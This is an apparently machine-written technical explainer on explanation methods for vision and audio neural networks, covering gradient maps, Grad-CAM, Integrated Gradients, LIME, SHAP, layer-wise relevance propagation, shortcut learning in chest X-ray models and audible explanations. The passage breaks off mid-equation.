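# Explaining the Outputs of Vision and Audio AI Models

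## What an explanation of a vision or audio model claims

A vision model takes an image and returns a label, a score or a description, and an audio model does the same with sound. Radiologists use vision models to help read mammograms and find nodules in the lung, while audio models transcribe speech and recognise sirens. Nearly all of these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a person wrote. They return an output without a reason, and researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to supply one. An explanation of this kind is a claim about the model, such as that a particular patch of lung or burst of high-pitched sound changed the score, and it can be wrong even when the output is right.

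Many of the field's examples come from medicine. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, compares a model output with no explanation to a pathology report that contains only the word "malignant" and a confidence of 94%. Many serious decisions require more information than that.

### From an image or a sound to a probability

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin et al., 2017) describes a pneumonia detector that is old by now, but simple enough to follow from end to end. Software first shrinks the chest X-ray to a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, about 50,000 brightness values. The grid then passes through 121 layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum to produce a number called its activation. CheXNet is a convolutional network, which means it slides the same small set of weights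 across the whole image. This produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the pattern in the weights.

The last layer combines the final feature maps into one number, the logit. This is a raw score, and it can take any value, positive or negative. A function called the sigmoid squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit.

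A logit of 0 gives a probability p of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes it a convenient scale for measuring how much a change in the image shifts a prediction.

Many X-ray models have more than one output. The models in *TorchXRayVision* (2021), an open software library, score up to 18 findings per image. A sample output in its documentation gives 0.36 for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), 0.72 for consolidation and 0.90 for infiltration. The scores need not add up to 1, since one patient can have several findings. A score between 0 and 1 is also not necessarily a probability. The documentation describes a rescaling that places 0.5 at the best cut-off for each finding, so a score of 0.72 does not mean that 72 in 100 such patients have the condition.

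Sound needs an extra step at the start to convert the recording into a spectrogram. A recording is a series of air-pressure readings, and its pitch is only implicit in how fast they rise and fall. A spectrogram makes the pitch explicit in an image with time on one axis, frequency on the other and loudness as brightness. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that this form suits networks that process two-dimensional data.

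In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) classified recordings of people speaking a single digit. Each clip was stored as 8,000 numbers, at 8,000 readings per second. The software cut it into overlapping slices of about 57 milliseconds, measured the strength of each frequency in every slice, and converted the strengths to decibels. The result, cropped slightly, was a picture of 227 × 227 cells, which went into a slightly altered version of AlexNet, a network designed for photographs. The network had ten outputs, one per digit, and identified the digit correctly about 96% of the time for speakers who were not in its training data. For a choice among exclusive classes like these, the usual last step is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that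 the probabilities sum to 1.

Later audio models keep the same outline. *AST* (2021), the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound every 10 milliseconds, splits it into 128 frequency bands, and cuts the resulting image into small overlapping patches for the network to process. An attribution map scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output, so it scores pixels for an X-ray and cells of time and frequency for a sound.

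An engineer can print every weight and activation in these models, but there are a great many of these numbers, and they come without labels for what they mean.

### What a gradient measures

Many explanation methods start from the gradient, which is how much the output changes when one input value changes slightly, divided by the change in that value. Suppose brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia logit by 0.002. The gradient for that pixel is 0.002 / 0.01, or 0.2. A negative gradient would mean that brightening the pixel lowers the score. Software can compute the gradients for all 50,000 pixels in a single backward pass through the network, which is a major reason to use them.

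A gradient describes the effect of small changes around one image, so it does not show what would happen if the pixel, or the whole rib it belongs to, were missing. The gradient also depends on whether the output is the probability or the logit. When the probability is already 0.99, the sigmoid is nearly flat, and raising the logit by 0.1 raises the probability by only about 0.001. A pixel can then look unimportant just because the model is already confident, which is one reason to use the gradient of the logit.

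### One output or the whole model

An explanation may concern a single output (why did this X-ray score 0.9?) or the model in general (what does it rely on when it scores pneumonia?). People easily mistake one for the other. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates this with a set of COVID-19 X-rays in which most of the positive images carried one hospital's watermark. Someone who sees an attribution map highlight the watermark in one image concludes that the model will respond to it in any image that has one. That may well be true, but one map cannot establish how the model will treat images nobody has examined yet.

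A post-hoc method computes an explanation for a model that was trained without regard to explanation. A model is interpretable by design if its own steps serve as the explanation. Post-hoc methods dominate in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, because many of the tools hospitals have bought are the usual complex, opaque networks.

A model's built-in explanations can be wrong about how it works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that any claim of built-in interpretability should be tested in the same way as a post-hoc method. Their paper is about language models, and their example is attention, the set of weights with which some networks combine the parts of an input. Researchers had treated those weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them.

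### Faithfulness and plausibility

Those tests should measure faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation reflects what the model computed, rather than plausibility, which is how right it looks to a person.

Suppose a hospital places a small metal letter in the corner of X-rays taken at the bedside. Bedside patients tend to be sicker, so the letter predicts pneumonia, and a network trained on these X-rays comes to depend on it. The network then gives a new X-ray a high pneumonia score, and the attribution map highlights the lower left lung, where pneumonia might appear. The map is plausible but not faithful, because covering the letter makes the score drop sharply, while covering the highlighted part of the lung barely changes it. An explanation method can make this error if it responds more to strong contrasts in the image than to the network's weights. A faithful map would have highlighted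 the metal letter, even though a radiologist would have found that absurd.

Nobody can tell the two maps apart by eye because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) report supporting evidence in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to depend on planted cues, including a hospital tag in radiographs, and found that the post-hoc methods they tested were ineffective at detecting the cues when the user did not already know what to look for.

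Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as erasing the parts of an input that an explanation ranks highest and checking how the output changes. Each test rests on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that covers several kinds of explanation, still treats faithfulness as an open problem because conclusions vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that perfect faithfulness is unattainable because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. They suggested asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input.

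### The COVID-19 X-ray shortcut

The metal letter is an invented example, but a similar real case did much to make the subject urgent. In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), at the University of Washington, trained models in the same way to find out what such models learn. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, in 2021.

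X-rays of the new disease were scarce, so developers had pooled images from separate sources. In the reconstruction, the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, and the 408 images with it came from scientific papers' figures and various websites. Any systematic difference between the two collections, even in the lettering on the images, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the university's Allen School (2021) that a system trained this way can learn to recognise datasets rather than any disease. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to detect, is called a shortcut.

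The networks did well on new images from the same pool but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did worse on the first pool, although all the Spanish images came from one region. DeGrave and colleagues checked some more ordinary explanations. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes it unlikely that the Spanish cases were merely harder to see.

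Attribution maps suggested what the networks were using. Some highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. The researchers then edited X-rays to check. When they swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative image, the logit for COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the positive image and rose by 13.85 in the negative one, which is enough to move a prediction from 0.1% to 99.9%. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's logit as much and only four raised the negative image's logit more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the logit by 6.57.

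These edits involved very few images and would prove little alone. Together with the drops in performance at other hospitals, they are hard to explain unless the models relied heavily on shortcuts.

In both collections, networks could also infer a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. A diagnostic model that relies on such cues may therefore pass a test at a new hospital while detecting very little disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that models should be explained before they are used clinically. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that doctors rarely or never relied on the COVID-19 models.

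Better data removes part of the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Other shortcuts are harder to remove. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The paper's own test of a newer model, trained on images and text, found a far smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, though the model's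 confidence still followed a pattern consistent with the drain shortcut.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of chest X-rays and found that networks trained on full images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs showing. This pattern held for an enlarged heart, one of the five conditions they tested, which is visible outside the lungs, but also for pneumonia, which is a disease of the lungs.

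Current systems still have this problem. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal X-rays, and the four recent models they tested changed their scores for diseases other than the intended one. The generator often enlarged the heart unintentionally, so some of those changes may have been correct. But that would not explain why one of the four models raised its score for every finding when a lung mass was added.

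### Five views and three questions

Researchers who accept all this still disagree about the remedy. The most common approach is to score parts of the input to show which pixels, or which moments and frequencies, affected the output. Advocates of interpretability by design would rather build models whose steps a person can follow, such as a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts (fluid around the lung, say) and computes its answer from those alone. Another group looks for recognisable features in the activations of an ordinary network. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), for example, sorts the features of chest X-rays into signs of a collapsed lung and signs of the drain that treats it. Models that produce language can also be asked to explain themselves in words. Some researchers would instead show how reliable the output is,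 without explaining the reasons for it, for example with a probability that matches how often the model is right.

These views differ on faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects the model's computation or only resembles what an expert hoped to see. They also differ on whether keeping a model understandable can require giving up some accuracy. The common belief was long that it can, but a growing number of researchers dispute this.

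Whether an explanation helps people make better decisions is a separate question from whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

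## The case for scoring the parts of an image

Supporters of attribution maps usually start with a network that already works. Replacing it with a model that is easier to understand would take time and might reduce accuracy, so they keep it unchanged and score the parts of each input.

Class Activation Mapping (CAM), a method from 2016, worked only on networks whose final layers had one simple form, so developers had to rebuild and retrain any other network before they could explain it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) reported in *Grad-CAM* that these changes raised the error rate of VGG-16, a standard network for classifying photographs, from 30.4% to 33.4%. Their own method uses numbers from the finished network without changing it, so the error rate stayed at 30.4%.

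The methods define a pixel's contribution to an output differently, and most of the other differences between them follow from that.

### The plain gradient

The simplest map is the gradient itself. If y is the logit of a class and x_i is the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's score is

s_i = ∂y / ∂x_i

Many versions multiply the gradient by the input value x_i. In a linear model, a coefficient times its input is exactly the amount that input adds to the output, and the product here is meant to measure the same thing. The maps tend to look speckled, so a common variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added.

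The comparison with a linear model breaks down wherever the network's response levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The function f rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, so it gives x no credit for the output, even though x is the only input.

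Selvaraju and colleagues instead objected that, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, gradient-style maps for "cat" and "dog" looked nearly identical.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. Units in that layer tend to respond to parts of objects, and each map still records roughly where in the image the response occurred. The calculation has five steps.

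1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A¹, A², and so on.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every cell of every map, and average it over the Z cells of each map. This gives each map one weight: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results.
4. Replace every negative number with 0, so that the map is L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).
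5. Stretch the result to the size of the image. In VGG-16 the map has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels.

A case with two tiny maps is easy to work by hand. Let the class be "husky", and let

A¹ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] with weight 0.5
A² = [[0, 0], [0, 2]] with weight −0.25

The weighted maps are [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, −0.5]], and their sum is [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]]. Step 4 turns this into [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]].

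The top-left corner counted for "husky" and the bottom-right corner counted equally against it, but the finished map is blank in the bottom-right corner. If the later layers are linear and the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, the two corners together add nothing to the logit. Someone looking at the finished map would see one bright corner and assume that the image supported "husky".

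Selvaraju and colleagues included the step because they wanted to locate the object that a class refers to, and without it their maps sometimes also highlighted other objects. They also proposed reversing the sign of the gradients to recover what the step hides, though a user has to know to do this. In the example, the reversal changes the weights to −0.5 and 0.25 and the map to [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]].

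### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the levelling-off problem by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. For photographs they suggest a black image. The software brightens the baseline gradually until it becomes the real image x, records the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the pixel:

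IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds in general:

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

In practice, developers approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. They can check the approximation by testing whether the scores add up to roughly the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for the baseline image.

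The choice of baseline affects the scores. With a black baseline, the factor (x_i − x′_i) is 0 for any black pixel, so that pixel scores 0 even if the model depends on its being dark. An image of random noise can also serve as the baseline, though Sundararajan and colleagues thought black might give cleaner pictures.

They also argued that their method, integrated gradients, is the only one that meets a few reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims. It provides four sets of requirements that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients meets.

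### Hiding parts of the image

Computing gradients requires access to the inside of the network. Another family of methods hides parts of the image and records how the score changes. These methods only need to run the model, so they suit products whose vendors keep the network secret.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. For an image, LIME first divides the picture into segments of similar colour and texture. It then makes many copies, each with a random selection of segments greyed out, and runs the model on all of them. Finally it fits a linear formula to the results:

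score ≈ w_0 + w_1 z_1 + … + w_n z_n

Here z_j is 1 if segment j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the fitted w_j is the segment's attribution. Copies that resemble the original get more weight in the fit. Sundararajan and colleagues object that all the copies may fall in a region where the model's output is flat, in which case an important segment can still score 0. They add that the computation grows with the number of parts, which is a good reason to use segments instead of pixels.

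SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It reveals the segments one at a time and records how much each one adds to the score. Since the amount depends on what is already visible, the rule averages over every possible order:

φ_j = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

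S is the set of segments that came before j, and v is the model's score when only those segments are visible. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 0 with everything hidden, 2 with only the head visible, 1 with only the body visible, and 4 with both. The head adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after the body, so its average contribution is 2.5. The body adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after the head, so its average is 1.5. The two averages sum to 4, the full change in the logit.

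Integrated Gradients also produces scores that sum to the full change, but it can divide that change differently from the Shapley rule. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley rule gives each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what experiment on the model could settle it.

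The Shapley rule also requires a lot of computation. Ten segments have 3,628,800 possible orders, although only 1,024 different combinations of visible and hidden segments. An exact calculation is infeasible for even a small image of 10,000 pixels, so practical versions of SHAP use segments, random samples or gradients.

RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), does without segments. It multiplies the image by several thousand coarse random masks M_1, M_2, and so on, and gives pixel p the score

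S(p) = (1 / (N × m)) Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) M_i(p)

where N is the number of masks, m is the average mask value and x ⊙ M_i is the masked image. Put simply, a pixel's score is the model's average output when that pixel is visible.

A related approach searches for the mask that changes the output most. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a model meant to detect chocolate sauce. Blurring the spoon lowered the model's score more than blurring the sauce.

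### What changes for vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. At every layer, the network uses attention weights to mix numbers from the other patches into each list. LIME, SHAP and RISE work on these models unchanged because they only run the model. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients also work unchanged.

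Grad-CAM needs an adjustment for vision transformers because they have no convolutional feature maps. Software can arrange the patches' numbers in a grid and treat them as maps, but after several layers have mixed information between patches, the numbers stored for one patch may reflect another part of the image. Attention rollout, a method from 2020, instead combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each original patch reaches the output. Its basic form produces the same map for every class. Transformer Attribution, from 2021, adds class-specific scores.

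These differences show up in tests. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, compared methods on both kinds of network by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels and tracking the model's outputs. On two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM usually came second of five methods, but on two transformers it came last on every measure. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends Integrated Gradients to the inner layers of a network, came first throughout. Some of the same researchers had invented it, and they also designed the measures.

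### Shortcuts that maps have exposed

The best argument for attribution maps is that they have led researchers to real faults. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used an older technique, Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses very accurately.

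The researchers made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the output and divides it among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

R is a unit's share of the output, and z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit whose share is 8, they receive 6 and 2.

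The neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags. To test the tag's effect, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut it out of horse photographs. This greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction but barely changed the neural network's. They then pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

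Reading thousands of maps by eye is slow, so the same researchers wrote software, SpRAy, that groups maps with similar patterns. It revealed a fault in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected the maps themselves. The network accepted only square images, so the photographs had been padded at the edges, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that came from the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that SpRAy can group maps from the network's inner layers. This helps with cues such as a colour cast, which does not stand out in an ordinary map because it covers the same pixels as everything else.

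Maps can also help researchers fix a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine, but its accuracy on new images was only 82%. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. With a more balanced set of the same size, accuracy rose to 90%.

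Saliency maps sometimes reveal a problem before accuracy does. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes models trained to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark on varying shares of the images. When about 25% of the images had the watermark, it already ranked near the top of 12 image segments in importance, with an average rank of about 2.3, but accuracy had shifted by only 3.6%.

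*Seeing Why* (2026) reports a more recent, unplanned discovery. Its maps showed a classifier's evidence for "leopard" running along the top edge of the picture, because the leopard photographs had a dark border. Blanking the outermost two pixels on every side cut accuracy on leopards to 10%. The researchers could compute exact maps for this classifier, which was a quantum one, so the case is weaker evidence about methods that only approximate what an ordinary network does.

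### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In these success stories, someone looked at the right map and recognised the problem. Adebayo and colleagues tested how often that is likely to happen by planting a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of training images. Adding the planted cue to a new image switched the models' predictions to that class more than 85% of the time.

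When the image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it. On X-rays of hands, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. On this scale, identical images score 1 and unrelated photographs score below 0.005. But maps from models that ignored the tag also resembled the ideal one, scoring from 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could easily conclude wrongly that such a model relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

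An engineer who does not suspect a tag may never examine an image that has one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of normal and tag-dependent models on images without tags, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their figures are less clear. For the hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which are weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but not in a way that would have led anyone to look for a tag.

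They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps. Warning people about possible cues did not change either median. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful without leading them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when people had the warning and also used TCAV, which tests for a concept the user names.

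Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain the information even if people cannot see it. They trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without, on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from one Integrated Gradients map which kind of network had produced it. On maps from new networks, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes and at least 98% of the time for three-dimensional ones (guessing would give 50%). For the three-dimensional shapes, it succeeded even when the image had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class.

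This answers the claim that the maps are uninformative, but it does not help an engineer much. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 networks they had already sorted by whether each used this cue. An engineer would not have such a collection for a shortcut they had not thought of.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) offer a more practical audit that needs only two extra models. To check whether a chest X-ray model relies on signs of the patient's sex, they train one model to do the same task on balanced data and another to predict sex. For each of the three models, they rank the regions of the image by average importance across a test set. If the audited model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's in a way that the balanced model's does not, the audited model is probably using the same features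 as the sex predictor. The method can detect cues that people can't see, but the user has to specify which attribute to test. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) builds on this method by keeping each image's ranking separate and grouping recurring patterns, so that averaging does not hide one shortcut among several.

The most serious challenge concerns the horse photographs. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three conditions: with watermarks on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, on half of each, and on none. The watermark helped predict the answer only in the first condition. They then computed maps for test images with and without the watermark, using five methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study.

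In all three conditions, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that figure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training explained 2% or 3%. The area received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks, which suggests that the maps were mostly responding to bright, sharp-edged shapes, although a network might have a good reason to process even an uninformative watermark, since it has to distinguish it from the animal.

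Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding still holds, because they tested it by cutting out the tag and pasting it elsewhere, which did not depend on the map. But Clark and colleagues' work undermines the inference that a model uses a tag because a map highlights it, at least for the methods they tested, which did not include Grad-CAM. A map can suggest which part of an image to edit, but the edit is needed to prove that the model uses that part.

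### Which question a map answers

A map explains one number in a model's output, so the same image can have different maps for different numbers. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering model for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" highlighted the lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap.

Elisha and colleagues argue that people often misread maps because nobody has told them which question the map answers. They classify the questions by whether the map explains a class alone or against an alternative, and by whether it concerns a single class or a group. Each question requires explaining a different number, and most methods in this section can explain any of these numbers.

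| Question | Number to explain |
|---|---|
| Why a sports car? | score for sports car |
| Why a sports car rather than a convertible? | score for sports car minus score for convertible |
| Why a sports car rather than another car? | score for sports car minus the summed scores for the other cars |
| Why a car? | summed scores for all cars |
| Why a car rather than a truck? | summed scores for cars minus summed scores for trucks |

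Their experiments measure how the model's outputs change when the highlighted pixels are removed. No one has yet tested whether people understand the maps better when they know the question.

A small example shows that the choice of question matters. The two small feature maps from earlier had weights of 0.5 and −0.25 for "husky". Suppose their weights for "shih-tzu" are 0.5 and −0.75. To explain why the model preferred husky to shih-tzu, Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the difference between the two logits, so the weights become 0 and 0.5, and the map is [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. The top-left corner was the only bright spot in the ordinary husky map, but it now scores 0 because it supports both breeds equally. The bottom-right corner, which was blank before, now accounts for the whole preference because it counts three times as heavily against shih-tzu as against husky.

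## The case for explanations that can be heard

The methods for scoring an image also work on a spectrogram, but the result is harder for a person to read. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch of a photograph is a dog's ear. On a spectrogram, the patch is a range of frequencies over a fraction of a second, and few people can tell what it would sound like. According to *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023), spectrograms are familiar to experts, but laypeople can struggle to interpret them.

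Sounds also overlap without hiding one another, as *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) points out. A single cell of a spectrogram can hold energy from a voice, a guitar and a drum, and a high score for the cell does not show which of them mattered. A pixel in a photograph usually belongs to one object, because that object hides whatever is behind it. One sound may also be scattered across the spectrogram. A sung note, for example, appears as a stack of separate lines at multiples of its lowest frequency, with other instruments in the gaps.

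In *Listen to Interpret*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022) imagine a home monitor that reports an alarm while a dog barks and a baby cries. Their ideal explanation would play only the alarm, so that the resident could hear what triggered the report. Mesaros and Drossos, with Schuller and others (2021), argue more generally that people already explain sounds with sounds, for instance by imitating the tone of voice that made a friend seem sad. They think pictures are less intuitive for audio tasks, especially for non-experts.

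### Turning relevance scores into sound

Becker and colleagues' work on spoken digits is also an early example of an audible explanation. One version, *AudioMNIST* (2018), uses 30,000 recordings and trains networks to recognise either the digit or the speaker's sex. Some networks take a spectrogram as input, and others take the waveform, the recording's raw readings. Layer-wise relevance propagation scores every spectrogram cell or waveform reading. The researchers used these scores to form hypotheses about what the networks relied on, then altered the recordings to test those hypotheses.

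Scores on a waveform are even harder to read than scores on a spectrogram, because a single reading, one of thousands per second, has no pitch and means nothing out of context. The researchers therefore also converted their maps into sound, and participants in their user study found the audible versions easier to interpret than the visual ones.

In *Explainable Acoustic Scene Classification*, Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) studied networks that recognise a setting from its background noise. They used Grad-CAM and another gradient method to map which parts of a recording contributed to the network's decision, then filtered out the rest so that a listener could hear what remained. Filtering makes the map easier to understand but no more faithful, since any error in the map carries over into the sound.

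### Switching instruments on and off

Early adaptations of LIME to music hid rectangles of the spectrogram, which cut through several sounds at once. *audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) instead uses a separation program to split a song into sources such as vocals, drums, bass and piano, then divides each source into stretches of time. The software creates thousands of mixes, each with a random selection of these parts switched on, runs the model on each mix, and fits LIME's linear formula to the results. The explanation is the handful of parts with the highest weights, which anyone can listen to.

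Haunschmid and colleagues tested audioLIME on 100 songs and two models that assign tags such as "rock" or "indie". They gave each model only the top-ranked parts of a song and checked whether it chose the same tag as for the full song. It did so more often with audioLIME's parts than with the rectangles from an earlier method, SLIME, or with parts drawn at random from those with positive weights. One model took the waveform as input, which audioLIME can handle because every mix is an ordinary recording.

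In one example, the model tagged a song "female vocalist" and the top three parts were all vocals by a female singer. Haunschmid and colleagues concluded that the model had learned the correct concept. The result only partly supports this, because the model needed the vocals but might have given the same tag to a male singer. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, similarly complain that audio explanation in general still consists mostly of scoring parts of the input. Properties such as a bright tone or a sustained texture are hard to infer from a highlighted region, so Das and Hitzler look for these properties in the network's activations.

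*Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* notes that using the same sources for every song also lets researchers count how often each source matters across a collection, which begins to describe the model as a whole. But separation programs can add artefacts that may affect the model's answer, and they handle only a few types of source. Explaining the alarm in a noisy house, for example, would require a program that could already separate alarms.

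### Building an explanation from learned sounds

Listen to Interpret (L2I), the method of Parekh and colleagues, learns its own parts from the training recordings. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram X as a product of two matrices:

X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a sound pattern, a particular mix of frequencies, and the matching row of H gives that pattern's strength at each moment. Neither matrix has negative entries, so patterns can only add together, as real sounds roughly do.

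The researchers first learn W and fix it. They then train a small network, the interpreter, to read the classifier's hidden layers and produce H. The training has two main goals: WH should reconstruct the recording, and a simple linear layer applied to H should reproduce the classifier's output. The importance of pattern k for a class is

r_k = z_k θ_k / max_l |z_l θ_l|

where z_k is the pattern's strength pooled over time and θ_k is its weight for that class in the linear layer. The software keeps the patterns whose importance exceeds a threshold and gives each its share of the recording. If a beep contributes 4 to a cell of WH, a hum contributes 1, and the recording's actual value there is 10, the beep gets 8.

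These importance scores come from the interpreter's linear layer, which imitates the classifier. Two models can give the same output for different reasons, so a good imitation is not enough to show that the classifier itself relied on the beep.

### Training a mask on the classifier itself

L-MAC avoids the imitation by testing its explanations on the classifier during training. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, train a second network, the decoder, to read the classifier's activations and output a mask M, which marks the cells of the spectrogram to keep. The decoder learns to minimise

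λ_in L(f(M ⊙ X), y) − λ_out L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), y) + R(M)

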